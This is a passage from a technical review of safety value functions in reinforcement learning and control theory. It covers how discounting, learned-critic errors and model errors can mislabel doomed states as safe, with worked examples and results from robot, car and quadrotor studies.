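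This condition is usable for a small finite system, but it usually doesn't hold in a continuous one. Doomed states just outside the viability kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail, as in the doubling system x' = 2x + u, and a trajectory can graze an obstacle with a margin only slightly below zero. A designer can fix the margin problem by giving all failure states a clearly negative margin, but this doesn't limit how long doomed states take to fail.

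A policy trained on such values inherits their errors. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn one value for both task reward and safety. They cap the task value at the discounted safety value of the current policy, so reward stops adding to the total once the cap applies. They conclude that the converged policy stays safe at all times, but they equate a non-negative discounted value with membership in the safe set only in the limit γ → 1. At γ = 0.9, the cap at state 10 of the chain would be 3.79 instead of the correct −1.

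The equation also averages over random next states, whereas a strict guarantee requires using the lowest value among them. If the next state has a one in ten chance of being worth −1 and is otherwise worth 3, the average is 2.6 but the lowest value is −1. Tests on simulated control tasks, with an adversary choosing the disturbances, produced almost no violations. These results are good evidence about those tasks, but the condition on γ still applies.

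### Critics that estimate the probability of failure

Another family of safety critics, used in *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan et al., 2020) and *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan et al., 2021), estimates discounted failure probability instead of margins. A failure state scores 1, and any other state scores γ times the expected score of the next state. A state from which failure is certain in exactly t steps therefore scores γ^t, and a state from which the policy never fails scores 0. The controller rejects actions whose score is above a threshold.

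Any positive threshold leaves distant failures undetected. The table gives the number of steps from which a certain failure passes the check.

| γ | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.9999 | 23,025 | 46,050 |

At γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, a robot that takes 50 control steps per second gets at most 4.6 seconds' warning. Whether that is enough depends on the system. In the doubling system, the doomed states that survive for 229 steps form a layer about 10⁻⁶⁸ thick, which is too thin to matter in any real system. The cart that rolls 1 millimetre per step towards the cliff is doomed from every position, but the critic classifies every position 23 centimetres or more from the edge as safe.

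Lowering the threshold creates a different problem. At γ = 0.99, a certain failure 459 steps away scores 0.0099, and so does a 1% chance of failing at the next step and otherwise staying safe forever. A designer may accept the second risk but not the first, and no threshold on this score can allow one while rejecting the other.

The two kinds of critic are closely related. If every non-failure state has a margin of 1 and every failure a margin of −1, the discounted safety value of a state that fails after t steps is 1 − 2γ^t. A threshold of zero on that value is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 on the discounted risk, and at γ = 0.99 it misses failures 69 or more steps away. Permanently safe states have a value of exactly 1 and doomed states have a lower value, so a threshold of 1 would separate them if the value were exact. This threshold is equivalent to the zero-risk criterion of Massiani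 and colleagues, and it leaves no room for estimation error. Castellano and colleagues drop discounting and learn only the safe or unsafe label.

### Raising γ during training

The most common remedy starts with a small γ and raises it as training proceeds. The strong contraction at small γ quickly removes errors from the initial guess. Each later stage starts from the previous stage's solution, which is a reasonable guess for the new γ. That solution is never below the new one, so with exact updates the values only need to decrease.

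As γ approaches 1, the discounted solution approaches the true safety value at each state, but the theory does not provide a single γ below 1 that is good enough for all states. In the infinite chain no such γ exists, because every γ below 1 mislabels all states beyond some point. Finishing training at γ = 1 does not solve this, because the update is then no longer a contraction and a value that is too low can again persist.

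A schedule's final discount factor is therefore worth checking. Hsu and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 in one experiment. In their humanoid experiments, Chen and colleagues raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 for the discounted baseline. At γ = 0.99, a state in the chain 14 steps from failure would still be marked safe.

### Making an early end count as failure

Hsu and colleagues changed the task so that discounting errs on the safe side. Their system has to reach a goal while avoiding failure. Let h(x) be positive inside the goal and negative outside. In the sign convention used here, their discounted equation is

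V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ l(x), h(x) } + γ min{ l(x), max{ h(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) } }.

If the episode ends before the system reaches the goal, h(x) is negative and the outcome counts as a failure. In a pure avoidance task, the same early end would count as a success. Hsu and colleagues prove that for every γ below 1, all states with non-negative value belong to the true set of states from which the system can reach the goal safely. The set of states with non-negative value grows with γ. It approaches the true set as γ → 1, provided that the true set has an interior and the value is not flat along its boundary.

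Reaching a goal safely ensures persistent safety only if the goal is a control invariant set without failure states. In the doubling system, |x| ≤ 0.5 is such a goal. A system that starts at exactly 1 can stay safe forever but can never reach this goal, so the method wrongly excludes that state. Discounting wrongly excludes more states near the edge, but none of these errors puts the system in danger.

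*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives a simpler score for the same idea. A trajectory's score is β^k if it first arrives safely in a trusted base set at step k, and 0 if it never does, where the discount β is below 1. For a fixed policy, the discounted score is positive in exactly the states where the undiscounted one is. In a deterministic system, the only error a positive threshold can cause is therefore to reject states from which safe arrival takes too long. When transitions are random, however, a positive score means only that safe arrival is possible.

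Hsu and colleagues' guarantee holds for the exact solution. On a grid of 81 × 241 cells, the sets they learned stayed inside the true set as γ rose. When they replaced the grid with neural networks, some states that the value marked as successful led to failure. The false-success rate was 6.6% to 7.9% for a simulated car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars.

### λ-Reachability: longer stretches of experience

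Chen and colleagues observed that γ in the discounted equation must be below 1 for training to converge and close to 1 for the values to be accurate. Their method, λ-Reachability, uses separate parameters for convergence and accuracy. It evaluates a fixed policy and does not search for the best one.

To update a state's value, the program draws a random number of steps n, which equals k with probability (1 − λ)λ^(k−1) and has mean 1/(1 − λ). It finds the lowest margin among the n states on the policy's path, starting from the current one. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the current value estimate of the state reached after n steps in this minimum; otherwise it ignores that state and all later ones. The new value is the average of the resulting minimum over these random draws.

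Each update uses old estimates only with probability δⁿ, so it multiplies any difference between estimates by at most the average of δⁿ, which is δ(1 − λ)/(1 − λδ). With λ = δ = 0.99, the setting in most of the experiments, this factor is about 0.5. For an update with γ = 0.99, the guaranteed upper bound on the factor is only 0.99.

When λ = 0, every stretch is one step long, and the method reduces to the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues with γ = δ. The chain can again be solved exactly for other settings. The table compares these results with the share of doomed states that the learned critic classified as safe when Chen and colleagues tested it on a simulated humanoid on flat ground.

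| λ | δ | Disagreement left after one update, at most | First doomed chain state marked safe | Doomed humanoid states called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 99% | 14 | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 98% | 14 | 31.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 1% | 14 | 17.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% | 40 | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 9% | 90 | not tested |

Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 improves both the accuracy of the exact solution and the guaranteed rate of convergence, which γ alone cannot do. But at any fixed λ below 1, a smaller δ still makes the exact solution less accurate while improving the guaranteed rate. On the humanoid, Chen and colleagues found that lowering δ did not speed up training and could slow convergence, and that the critic then classified more doomed states as safe.

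The humanoid was a simulated Unitree G1 with 37 joints. Chen and colleagues first trained a walking policy for each of three tasks: flat ground, rough ground with slopes and stairs, and flat ground with balls launched at the robot. They then recorded 2,048 simulated robots for 1,000 steps each, with random events that pushed the robots towards failure. They evaluated the critic by the share of the time before a failure during which it gave warning, and by the share of doomed states that it classified as safe.

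| Simulated task | Warning time, λ-Reachability | Warning time, discounted baseline | Doomed states called safe, λ-Reachability | Doomed states called safe, discounted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 99.98% | 22.1% | 0.2% | 49.3% |
| Rough ground | 97.9% | 21.9% | 6.5% | 59.7% |
| Thrown balls | 99.4% | 22.6% | 6.1% | 60.5% |

The new method came close to a critic trained directly on the recorded outcomes, which called between 0.1% and 2.7% of doomed states safe. But its gap from the baseline probably has more to do with speed than with discounting bias. Both (λ = 0, δ = 0.99) and (λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99) accept state 14 of the chain, yet the second did much better on the humanoid. (λ = 0.99, δ = 0.5), which has the same bias in the chain as (λ = 0.5, δ = 0.99) but uses stretches averaging 100 steps instead of two, did better still.

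One-step updates pass information about a failure back to earlier states one step at a time. The simulated runs had only 2,000 training steps. The targets came from a slowly changing copy of the network, which moved 5% of the way to the current network every ten steps, equivalent to about ten complete renewals over the run. Training the baseline for much longer might have closed part of the gap.

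On a real G1 with 29 joints, the advantage was smaller. λ-Reachability marked 20% of doomed states as safe when people pushed the robot and 31% when they threw balls at it, compared with 45% and 72% for the baseline. In the pushing test, λ = 0.5 did slightly better than λ = 0.99, marking 19% of doomed states as safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that long stretches learned in simulation depend on a predictable future, which a real robot with noisy sensors doesn't have.

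They prove that the exact solution approaches the true safety value as λ → 1 and is never lower than that value for any λ below 1. The bias therefore still makes states look safer than they are. Real recordings also end, and the program capped stretches at 200 steps. Chen and colleagues leave open how much bias this adds. They also assumed that a robot still safe at the end of its recording would remain safe, so the error rates do not count failures after that point.

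### A discount that keeps the sign

Mixing in the present margin is what allows a doomed state to score above zero. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, instead multiply each future margin by a discount and take the lowest result. They work mainly with the task of reaching a target and state that the avoidance version is analogous. In discrete time it is

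V(x) = min{ l(x), γ max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

For a given trajectory, this is the lowest value of γ^t times the margin at step t. The factor γ^t is positive, so it cannot turn a failure into a success. The update is still a contraction with factor γ. El-Hajj and colleagues took the value function from earlier work by Choi and colleagues and added the update and a proof that the function is the update's only solution.

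In the chain, V_k = −γ^k, so every doomed state has a negative value at any γ. Permanently safe states all have value 0, because their margins are never negative and the discount shrinks them toward 0 over time. The value therefore no longer shows how much margin a safe state has. For a failure margin of −1, the value is the negative of the discounted risk, and the boundary between safe and doomed states is at zero.

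The sign is therefore exact, but a small error can change it. At γ = 0.9, a state 44 steps from failure has a value of −0.0097, so an error of 0.01 can make it look safe. Stopping the computation early can also leave the wrong sign. Suppose an error gives state A, which can stay safe forever, a value of −0.5. Each update multiplies this by 0.9, so the value approaches 0 but stays negative after any finite number of updates. After 50 updates it is −0.0026, close to the value of a state that will fail in 57 steps. Starting from non-negative values avoids this problem, because updates then never make the value of a permanently safe state negative.

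El-Hajj and colleagues tested the avoidance version on a simulated car that moves at 1 metre per second and must steer around a disc. They trained a network with an update step of 0.1 seconds and a discount rate of 1 per second, which makes γ about 0.905 per update. The boundary of the learned safe set agreed well with a reference solution computed over a long finite horizon.

The test provides little evidence about distant failures. With the listed radius of 0.5 metres and turning rate of at most 1 radian per second, a car heading straight for the centre is doomed only within about 1.12 metres of it, and then hits the disc in less than a second, before the discount has had much effect. The convergence proofs cover exact updates and finer and finer time steps. El-Hajj and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether training converges when a network has to fit the values after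 each update.

### Training backwards from a fixed end

A finite horizon makes discounting unnecessary. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) compute a value V(x, k) for each time step k up to a fixed end K. At step K, the value equals the margin. At earlier steps, it is the smaller of the present margin and the best value reachable at step k + 1, assuming the worst disturbance. The values at each step depend only on the margin and the values at the next step, so the recursion has a unique solution without needing a contraction.

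Errors accumulate as the computation moves backward in time. Feng and colleagues split the horizon into windows, each with its own network, and start with the last window. Before they freeze a window's network and use its values as the end condition for the preceding window, they correct those values with simulated runs of the learned controller. The correction gives extra weight to states that the network classifies as safe but from which the controller fails in simulation.

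The method also needs the best control and the worst disturbance at each state. In the systems studied, each input enters the dynamics linearly, so in continuous time the best choice is always at one end of its range. The program tries both ends of each input in turn and compares the values of the resulting states. A second network learns to imitate these choices. The method is called "gradient-free" because this comparison replaces calculating how the value changes with each state variable.

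In one test, a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to pass through a gate while keeping its speeds within limits. The value function marked as safe 0.14% of the starting states from which the learned controller failed, compared with 68% for a reinforcement learning baseline and 2% for a network trained on the continuous-time equation. It marked 3.73% of all states as safe, and a statistical check certified nearly all of that region, 3.65% of the state space, as having a violation rate of at most 1%. The region is small mainly because gravity makes the quadrotor break the vertical speed limit from most random starting states.

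Feng and colleagues then trained a safety filter for simulated racing that takes an image of the track as input. In 50 trials of 40 seconds each, the car with the filter had no collisions on familiar or new tracks. With the same controller but no filter, it collided in 56% of trials on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. A small physical car completed ten laps without a collision when it used the filter, but collided three times in the first lap without it.

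These values only cover safety up to step K. In the chain, an exact computation with K = 100 gives −1 to every state up to 100 and a positive value to state 101. This limit is at least explicit and does not depend on the size of the margins, whereas discounting with γ = 0.99 already marks state 14 as safe. A longer horizon brings the result closer to the viability kernel under Bertsekas's compactness condition. Feng and colleagues add that their method does not converge to the exact optimum of a discrete-time system, because it only considers controls at the ends of their ranges.

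Feng and colleagues also train a version in which the system must reach a target safely before step K. If the target is a control invariant set that contains no failure states, it plays the same role as the terminal constraint in model predictive control. An exact solution then guarantees permanent safety without requiring γ or K to approach a limit.

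## Errors in a learned safety critic, and what a margin can buy

A critic trained without discounting still makes small errors, and these can add up until the system fails. Suppose every estimate the critic makes is within e of the correct undiscounted safety value.

### How small errors add up

Let Q(x, u) again be the true safety value of action u in state x, and V(x) the highest such value over all actions. The policy picks the action with the highest estimate, which we can call a. The truly best action has an estimate of at least V(x) − e, so the estimate for a is at least that high. The true value of a is at most e below its estimate, which gives

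Q(x, a) ≥ V(x) − 2e.

By the safety Bellman equation, Q(x, a) is no larger than the value of the next state x', so V(x') ≥ V(x) − 2e. The policy can therefore lose up to 2e of true value at every step. If the starting state has value v, the state after N steps has value at least v − 2eN. Because the margin is never below the value, this bound guarantees safety for only the first v/(2e) steps.

With v = 1 and e = 0.01, the guarantee covers 50 steps, which is one second for a robot that takes 50 control steps per second. To cover an hour, e would have to be below about 0.000003.

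A simple system reaches this bound. Its state is a position x on a line, which is also its safety margin, and it has two actions. "Stay" leaves x unchanged and "slip" lowers it by 2e, here 0.02. The system can stay forever, so the true value is x for staying and x − 0.02 for slipping. A critic that underestimates staying by 0.01 and overestimates slipping by 0.01 gives both actions the value x − 0.01. If the policy breaks the tie by slipping, a system that starts at 1 reaches 0 after 50 steps and fails at step 51, although it could have stopped safely at any earlier step.

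This is a worst case, because the critic has to make nearly the largest possible error at every position, always in the harmful direction. If it ranks the actions correctly at even one position, the system stops there and stays safe. A long run of such errors would be very unlikely if they were independent. But a network's errors at neighbouring states tend to be similar, and a policy that picks the highest estimate favours actions that the critic overrates. Rao and colleagues also point out that a small change in a critic can completely change which action it ranks highest.

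A learned value function can therefore label states almost correctly and still produce a bad policy. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, tested DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time safety equation. In a large simulated room full of spheres, DeepReach marked a set of states as safe for a quadrotor. All but 0.7% of them were in a reference set of states from which the quadrotor could avoid every obstacle for one second. Yet when it followed DeepReach's own policy, it collided from 13% of the marked states. With the same training budget in much smaller rooms, collision rates were 0.1% to 0.3%. Tabbara (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, also warns that a learned value may differ from the safety that the learned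 policy achieves.

The loss cannot add up if the true values have a wide enough gap. Suppose no state has a value between −1 and 9. If the critic's error is always below 5, the system loses less than 10 per step, so a system that starts at 9 or above can never cross the gap. The doubling system x' = 2x + u has this gap if we cut off its values at −1, because every safe state has a value of at least 9. But a continuous function cannot approximate a jump of 10 with an error below 5 on both sides, so an ordinary network narrowly fails to meet the condition.

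### Why a stricter threshold does not cure it

A safety filter can be set to accept an action only if the critic's estimate of its value reaches a threshold. If the critic overestimates by at most e, a threshold of e or more ensures that every accepted action has a true value of at least zero and is therefore safe. This guarantee doesn't help when the agent reaches a state where the filter accepts no action.

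Suppose state A has one action, which leads to state B. From B, the system can return to A or move to a doomed state. A and B both have a margin of 0.03, so the system can alternate between them forever. The move to the doomed state has a true value of −0.01. A critic with e = 0.02 might correctly rate the action at A at 0.03 but rate both actions at B at 0.01.

| Threshold | What the filter does |
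|---|---|
| 0.01 or lower | Accepts the fatal action at B |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.03 | Accepts the move from A to B, then accepts nothing at B |
| Above 0.03 | Accepts nothing in either state |

No threshold works. At 0.02 the filter keeps only A, which is truly safe, but the set containing only A is not control invariant because A's one action leads out of the set. At B, the estimates give the controller no basis for choosing an action. This is one way a cautious threshold can fail, as Castellano and colleagues warn.

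On the line, with a threshold of 0.5, the filter rejects both actions starting at step 25, when the system is at 0.5. If the controller then falls back on the action with the highest estimate, the system keeps slipping and still fails at step 51.

A threshold gives the system time to respond. If the filter has accepted every action so far with a threshold c, the current state has a true value of at least c − e. Even the critic's own policy is then safe for another (c − e)/(2e) steps. With c = 0.5 and e = 0.01, this is 24 steps, or about half a second at 50 steps per second. That may be enough to switch to a backup policy, if there is a reliable one that works from that state.

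The exact safety value doesn't have this problem, because each of its level sets at zero or above is control invariant. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use this property to control a robot arm with a 14-dimensional state. Each short plan must end in a state with a non-negative safety value. They prove that, with an exact value and a safe start, the controller can always find another such plan. For the learned value, they raise the threshold from zero to a small positive number and argue that this buffer keeps the set control invariant. The example of A and B shows that a buffer alone cannot ensure this.

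Changing the threshold during operation does not give a strict guarantee either. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold for switching to the learned safe policy by comparing its learned safety value before and after each step. This gives a probabilistic guarantee on the average rate of actions that are unsafe according to the learned value. A failure can still occur when the average rate is low, and the rate itself depends on the same imperfect critic.

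### When a margin is enough

A margin is enough if, from every state in the set, some action leads to a point inside the set at least as far from the edge as the largest one-step error can push the system.

In the doubling system, suppose each step can end up to 0.05 away from where the controller aimed. The set |x| ≤ 0.95 absorbs this error. From 0.95, full correction leads to 0.9, so the system ends at 0.95 at most. The whole viability kernel, |x| ≤ 1, does not absorb it, because full correction from 1 leads back to 1, and an error of 0.05 can then put the system at 1.05, where it is doomed. The set |x| ≤ 1 − d absorbs errors of up to d, provided d is at most 0.5. If errors can be larger than 0.5, no set absorbs them.

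The same condition applies to errors in the critic. Let W be a function that never exceeds the safety margin, and take the set of states where W is at least some a ≥ 0. Suppose that from each of these states, some action leads to a state where W is at least a + 2e. If the policy estimates W at every possible next state to within e and picks the highest estimate, the W it reaches is at most 2e below the best available. W is then still at least a at the next state, so the system never leaves the set. In the doubling system with W = 10 − |x|, the system stays in the set |x| ≤ 0.95 if the critic's error is at most 0.025.

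The exact safety value often does not satisfy this condition. When the worst moment still lies ahead, V(x) equals the best value available at the next state, so no action can raise it. For example, if a car must already brake at full strength to stop before a wall, perfect braking keeps its safety value constant and any mistake lowers it.

Scoring actions with Q can also fail to favor an action that moves the system back inside. Suppose the system on the line gets a third action, "climb", which raises x by 0.05. Since Q cannot exceed the current margin, climbing and staying both have a true score of x, and a critic with an error of 0.01 can rate slipping equal to both. If the policy instead compares the values of the next states, climbing scores 0.07 higher than slipping, and an error of 0.01 in each estimate cannot reverse that order.

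Control barrier functions include an explicit condition for returning towards the safe set after an error. In the sign convention used here, such a function W never exceeds the safety margin, and from every state some action gives W(x') ≥ βW(x), with β between 0 and 1. If β is below 1 and an error has pushed W below zero, that action moves W back towards zero. β describes how fast the system can recover, unlike a discount factor, which sets how much a later failure counts.

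A policy that picks the next state with the highest estimate of W satisfies

W(x') ≥ βW(x) − 2e.

If W starts at −2e/(1 − β) or above, it never falls below that level. The designer can therefore guarantee permanent safety by requiring W to stay below the true margin everywhere by an allowance of at least 2e/(1 − β). With e = 0.01, this allowance must be at least 0.2 for β = 0.9 and 2 for β = 0.99. At β = 1 no finite allowance is enough, because the losses of 2e keep adding up.

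*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method that scores state-action pairs directly, so the controller doesn't need a model of the system while it runs. The researchers tighten the safety constraint and slightly relax the barrier condition. If the learning error is bounded, their controller always has an acceptable action and respects the original constraint. This guarantee applies when they learn the scoring function from an expert controller that is already safe. They also train a version by reinforcement learning, but give no formal guarantee for it because its learning error could be unbounded.

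### Refining an almost-safe function

If a learned function is wrong in only a few places, a designer can repair it by using it as the starting point for an exact computation. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) do this with RefineCBF in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*. The method first lowers the learned function wherever it exceeds the safety margin, then applies the undiscounted safety update on a grid of states. They prove that if the updates converge, the states with non-negative values form a control invariant set that contains no failure states, even under disturbances from a known range.

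The intermediate results can be less safe than the original. Tonkens and colleagues call a state a false positive if the function marks it as safe but it lies outside the viability kernel. Ordinary updates can create new false positives, because a state that can reach a false positive also starts to look safe.

The doubling system shows how this happens. Suppose a learned function correctly marks |x| ≤ 0.5 as safe, but also marks the doomed states from 1.5 to 2 as safe. After one ordinary update, every state from −0.75 to 1.5 counts as safe, including the doomed states between 1 and 1.5 that the original function had rejected. Further updates lower the upper limit to 1.25, then 1.125, and so on toward 1, but it never reaches 1.

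A two-phase variant, SafeAdapt-RefineCBF, avoids this problem. In the retraction phase, updates can only lower values, so the set of states marked as safe can only shrink. In the example, this removes the false strip in two rounds and leaves |x| ≤ 0.5, which is control invariant. The refining phase then uses ordinary updates to expand this set without adding doomed states. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the number of false positives never rises in either phase.

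The proof requires the retraction phase to converge. In practice, the program ends this phase once values change by less than a chosen tolerance, which can be too early if the values drift slowly, as they do for the cart near the cliff. If the original function contains no control invariant set, the retraction removes every state, and the refining phase cannot restore any.

A faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only states near the boundary of the proposed safe set. It finds the largest control invariant set inside the proposed set but cannot add states outside it. Tonkens and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated ground robot that discovered obstacles while driving. They started from a separate safety function for each obstacle. Taking the minimum of these functions is too optimistic, since a robot between two obstacles may be able to avoid either one but not both.

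Controllers that combined the separate functions without refinement collided. So did controllers that recomputed the safety value from scratch, because the computation took too long. With HJ-Patch on an ordinary processor, the robot avoided collisions in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, according to the logs, updated values were sent to the filter late. Even correct updates do not guarantee safety when a new obstacle appears, because the robot may already be in a state where the obstacle makes a collision unavoidable.

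### Correcting a value by a tested offset

When a system has too many state variables for a grid, simulation can show how far to raise the threshold. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, simulate the policy derived from a learned value function and record which starting states lead to failure within a horizon T. The offset is the highest learned value among those states, so by definition the policy is safe until T from every start with a higher value. The method does not need a control invariant set, because the test covers the policy's whole trajectory.

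Finding the exact offset would require testing every state, so Lin and Bansal use random samples. They simulate N starts with values above the current offset. If any fail, they raise the offset to the highest value among the failures and repeat with new samples. They stop when all N starts survive. To guarantee that at most a share ε of the remaining states is unsafe, except with probability η, they need

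N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 1).

For ε = 0.001 and η = 10⁻¹⁶, this is 75,683 simulations per round.

Lin and Bansal first tried the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a disc of radius 0.25 metres. When they deliberately trained the network for only 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000, the offset was 0.3728. With full training it was −0.0016, which means the learned value was slightly too cautious. For three cars avoiding each other, a problem with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. In a final check, about five of a million starts from the remaining set failed.

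A single offset can exclude safe states unnecessarily, because one badly learned region raises the threshold everywhere. For the undertrained car, most errors occurred near one heading. Grouping states by predicted error and giving each group its own offset enlarged the recovered safe set by 35%. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), Lin and Bansal also allowed some simulated starts to fail and weakened the guarantee accordingly. For the three cars, this increased the volume of the assured set from 0.56 to 0.81 but lowered the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974%.

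Later work uses this kind of correction too. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies it to a learned value function, and Jang and Xiao use it to compare methods at the same level of statistical assurance. In their most cluttered car scenes, which had 40 obstacles, their own method kept 90% of the true safe set after correction, while six competing methods kept between 21% and 75%.

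Jang and Xiao apply the margin to the one-step condition instead of the threshold. Their network structure keeps the value from exceeding a smoothed version of the safety margin. Training then enlarges the region marked as safe, but penalises any state in that region where the best control does not raise the value along the trajectory by at least 0.02 per second. In nine settings with few enough nearby obstacles, the trained car had no collisions and the network marked no doomed state as safe, within the accuracy of the reference grid. All failures in the car tests occurred in more crowded settings.

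Because this training uses a penalty, small violations can remain, and Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee. They show that if the learned value is too high by b at some state, the violations along the policy's trajectory from there must add up to at least b. For an overestimate of 1, the violations must average at least 1 per second over one second, the horizon in their tests, but only 0.01 per second over 100 seconds.

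*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) derives an offset that holds for every state, without sampling. If a network satisfies the continuous-time safety equation to within ε₂ everywhere and matches the margin at the final time to within ε₁, its value is wrong by at most ε₁ + ε₂T at the start of a horizon T. The paper checks both conditions by formal verification. If both errors are 0.01, the offset is 0.02 for a one-second horizon and 1.01 for a 100-second horizon. As with a critic that loses 2e per step, no fixed offset of this kind covers an unlimited horizon.

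The sampled guarantee also covers only a share of starting states, not a share of operating time. When a run ends at T, the system may be in a state whose value is below the offset, and the guarantee does not cover running the policy again from there. Even if the system restarted every second from a freshly sampled state, an unsafe share of 0.1% would allow an average of one failure every 17 minutes.

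If a designer knows a control invariant set that contains no failure states, they can remove the time limit by adding a terminal constraint to the test. A simulated run then passes only if it avoids failure and ends inside that set. If the simulation is accurate, every start that passes is safe forever, but up to a fraction ε of untested starts may still fail because the test only covers a sample.

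## Errors in the model of the world

A safety value computed without error can still be wrong for the real system, because it is exact only for the model used to compute it. Engineers estimate that model from measurements or take it from a simulator, so it always contains some error. A small enough error changes the chance of failure only slightly over a fixed number of steps, but over unlimited time an arbitrarily small error can change it from 0 to 1.

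### How small risks compound

Suppose a controller has a one in a million chance of failing at every step, whatever happened before. It survives N steps with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N, which is 99.9% after a thousand steps, 37% after a million and 0.005% after ten million, and approaches zero as N grows. A robot that takes 50 control steps per second reaches a million steps in about five and a half hours. To keep its chance of failure below 1% over a year of continuous operation, the risk per step would have to be below about 6 × 10⁻¹².

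Repeated risk makes eventual failure certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at every later step, the total can't exceed 2%, so the system stays safe forever with probability at least 98%. To cap the probability of ever failing, a designer therefore needs the risks of all future steps to add up to a small number. In practice, the system usually has to reach a region where the risk is exactly zero.

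### A tiny change in the transition law

*Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2012) shows how sensitive this makes infinite-time safety to the model. The system has a fixed controller, so the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Let A be the safe region and u(x) the probability that the system stays in A forever if it starts at x. Then u(x) is zero outside A, and inside A it equals the average of u over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

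Like the undiscounted safety equation, this one can have several solutions, and u = 0 everywhere is always one. The true probability is the largest solution that never exceeds 1. The upper limit of u over all states is therefore either 0 or 1, because if it were, say, 0.6, dividing u by 0.6 would give a larger solution that still never exceeds 1. So if any state has a positive chance of staying safe forever, some states have a chance equal to 1 or as close to 1 as we like.

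Now suppose the model is slightly wrong. At each step, the real system follows the model with probability 1 − δ and jumps to a new state with probability δ. The new state is drawn from a fixed distribution and lies outside A with probability q > 0. The probability of any event at the next step then differs from the model's by at most δ. Tkachev and Abate measure the error by comparing the expected next value of every function bounded by 1, which gives an error of at most 2δ. Both errors can be made as small as we like by choosing a small enough δ.

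However, the real system now has a probability of at least δq of leaving A at the next step from every state. The probability that it stays in A for N steps is therefore at most (1 − δq)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. So even if the probability of staying safe forever from some state is 1 in the model, it is 0 in the real system, however small δ is.

Over N steps, the same error changes the survival probability by at most δN. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the bound is negligible for a thousand steps, but for a billion steps it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. Tkachev and Abate point out that existing numerical methods for finite horizons have the same limitation, since their error bounds also grow in proportion to the horizon.

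Small model errors change a discounted objective only slightly, because discounting gives little weight to distant failures. If a permanently safe system starts to fail with probability δ at each step, its probability of ever failing jumps from 0 to 1, but its discounted failure probability rises from 0 to only γδ/(1 − γ + γδ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and δ equal to one in a million, this is about 0.0001.

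### Absorbing sets

A set is absorbing if a system inside it stays there with probability one. The random jump above destroys every absorbing set within A, because it gives the system a chance of leaving from every state. Tkachev and Abate prove that infinite-time safety depends on absorbing sets. If A is compact (for ordinary state spaces, closed and bounded) and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, then the chance of staying in A forever is zero from every state if and only if A contains no nonempty absorbing set.

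The proof uses the same kind of shrinking sets as the search for the viability kernel. Let Aₙ be the set of states that survive n steps with probability one. If none of these sets is empty, compactness ensures that they have states in common, and these common states form an absorbing set. So if A contains no absorbing set, some Aₘ is empty, and every state has a chance below 1 of surviving m steps. Continuity and compactness ensure that one state has the highest such chance, ρ, which is therefore below 1. The chance of survival is at most ρ² after 2m steps and ρ³ after 3m steps, and it tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

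Compactness matters here. Suppose the states are the whole numbers from 1 upwards, and from state n the system fails with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise moves to n + 1. No set of these states is absorbing, since each state carries some risk. Yet a system that starts at 1 has a probability of about 29% of surviving forever, because it keeps moving to states with less risk.

In the doubling system, a slightly larger disturbance can turn guaranteed safety into certain failure. Suppose the state follows x' = 2x + u + w, where w is a random disturbance between −d and d, and the controller pushes the state towards zero as before. With d = 0.5, the set |x| ≤ 0.5 is absorbing, because the controller cancels the state and only w remains. With any larger d, no absorbing set exists and failure is certain. At d = 0.6, for example, four disturbances near 0.6 in a row can take the state from 0 to 0.6,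 0.8, 1.2 and 2. Above 1.6, even the most favourable disturbance can't stop the growth. If all disturbances between −0.6 and 0.6 are equally likely, the chance of such a run in any four steps is at least one in 125,000. On average, recovery therefore becomes impossible within half a million steps, but a test of a few thousand steps would probably end without a failure.

If A contains an absorbing set, the chance of staying safe from a state outside that set can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Tkachev and Abate estimate this chance by cutting out a small neighbourhood of the largest absorbing set. The rest of A contains no absorbing set, so the system soon either fails or enters the neighbourhood. A finite calculation can find the probability of each outcome, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. The only other error is the chance that the system fails after entering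 the neighbourhood, which is small if the neighbourhood is well chosen.

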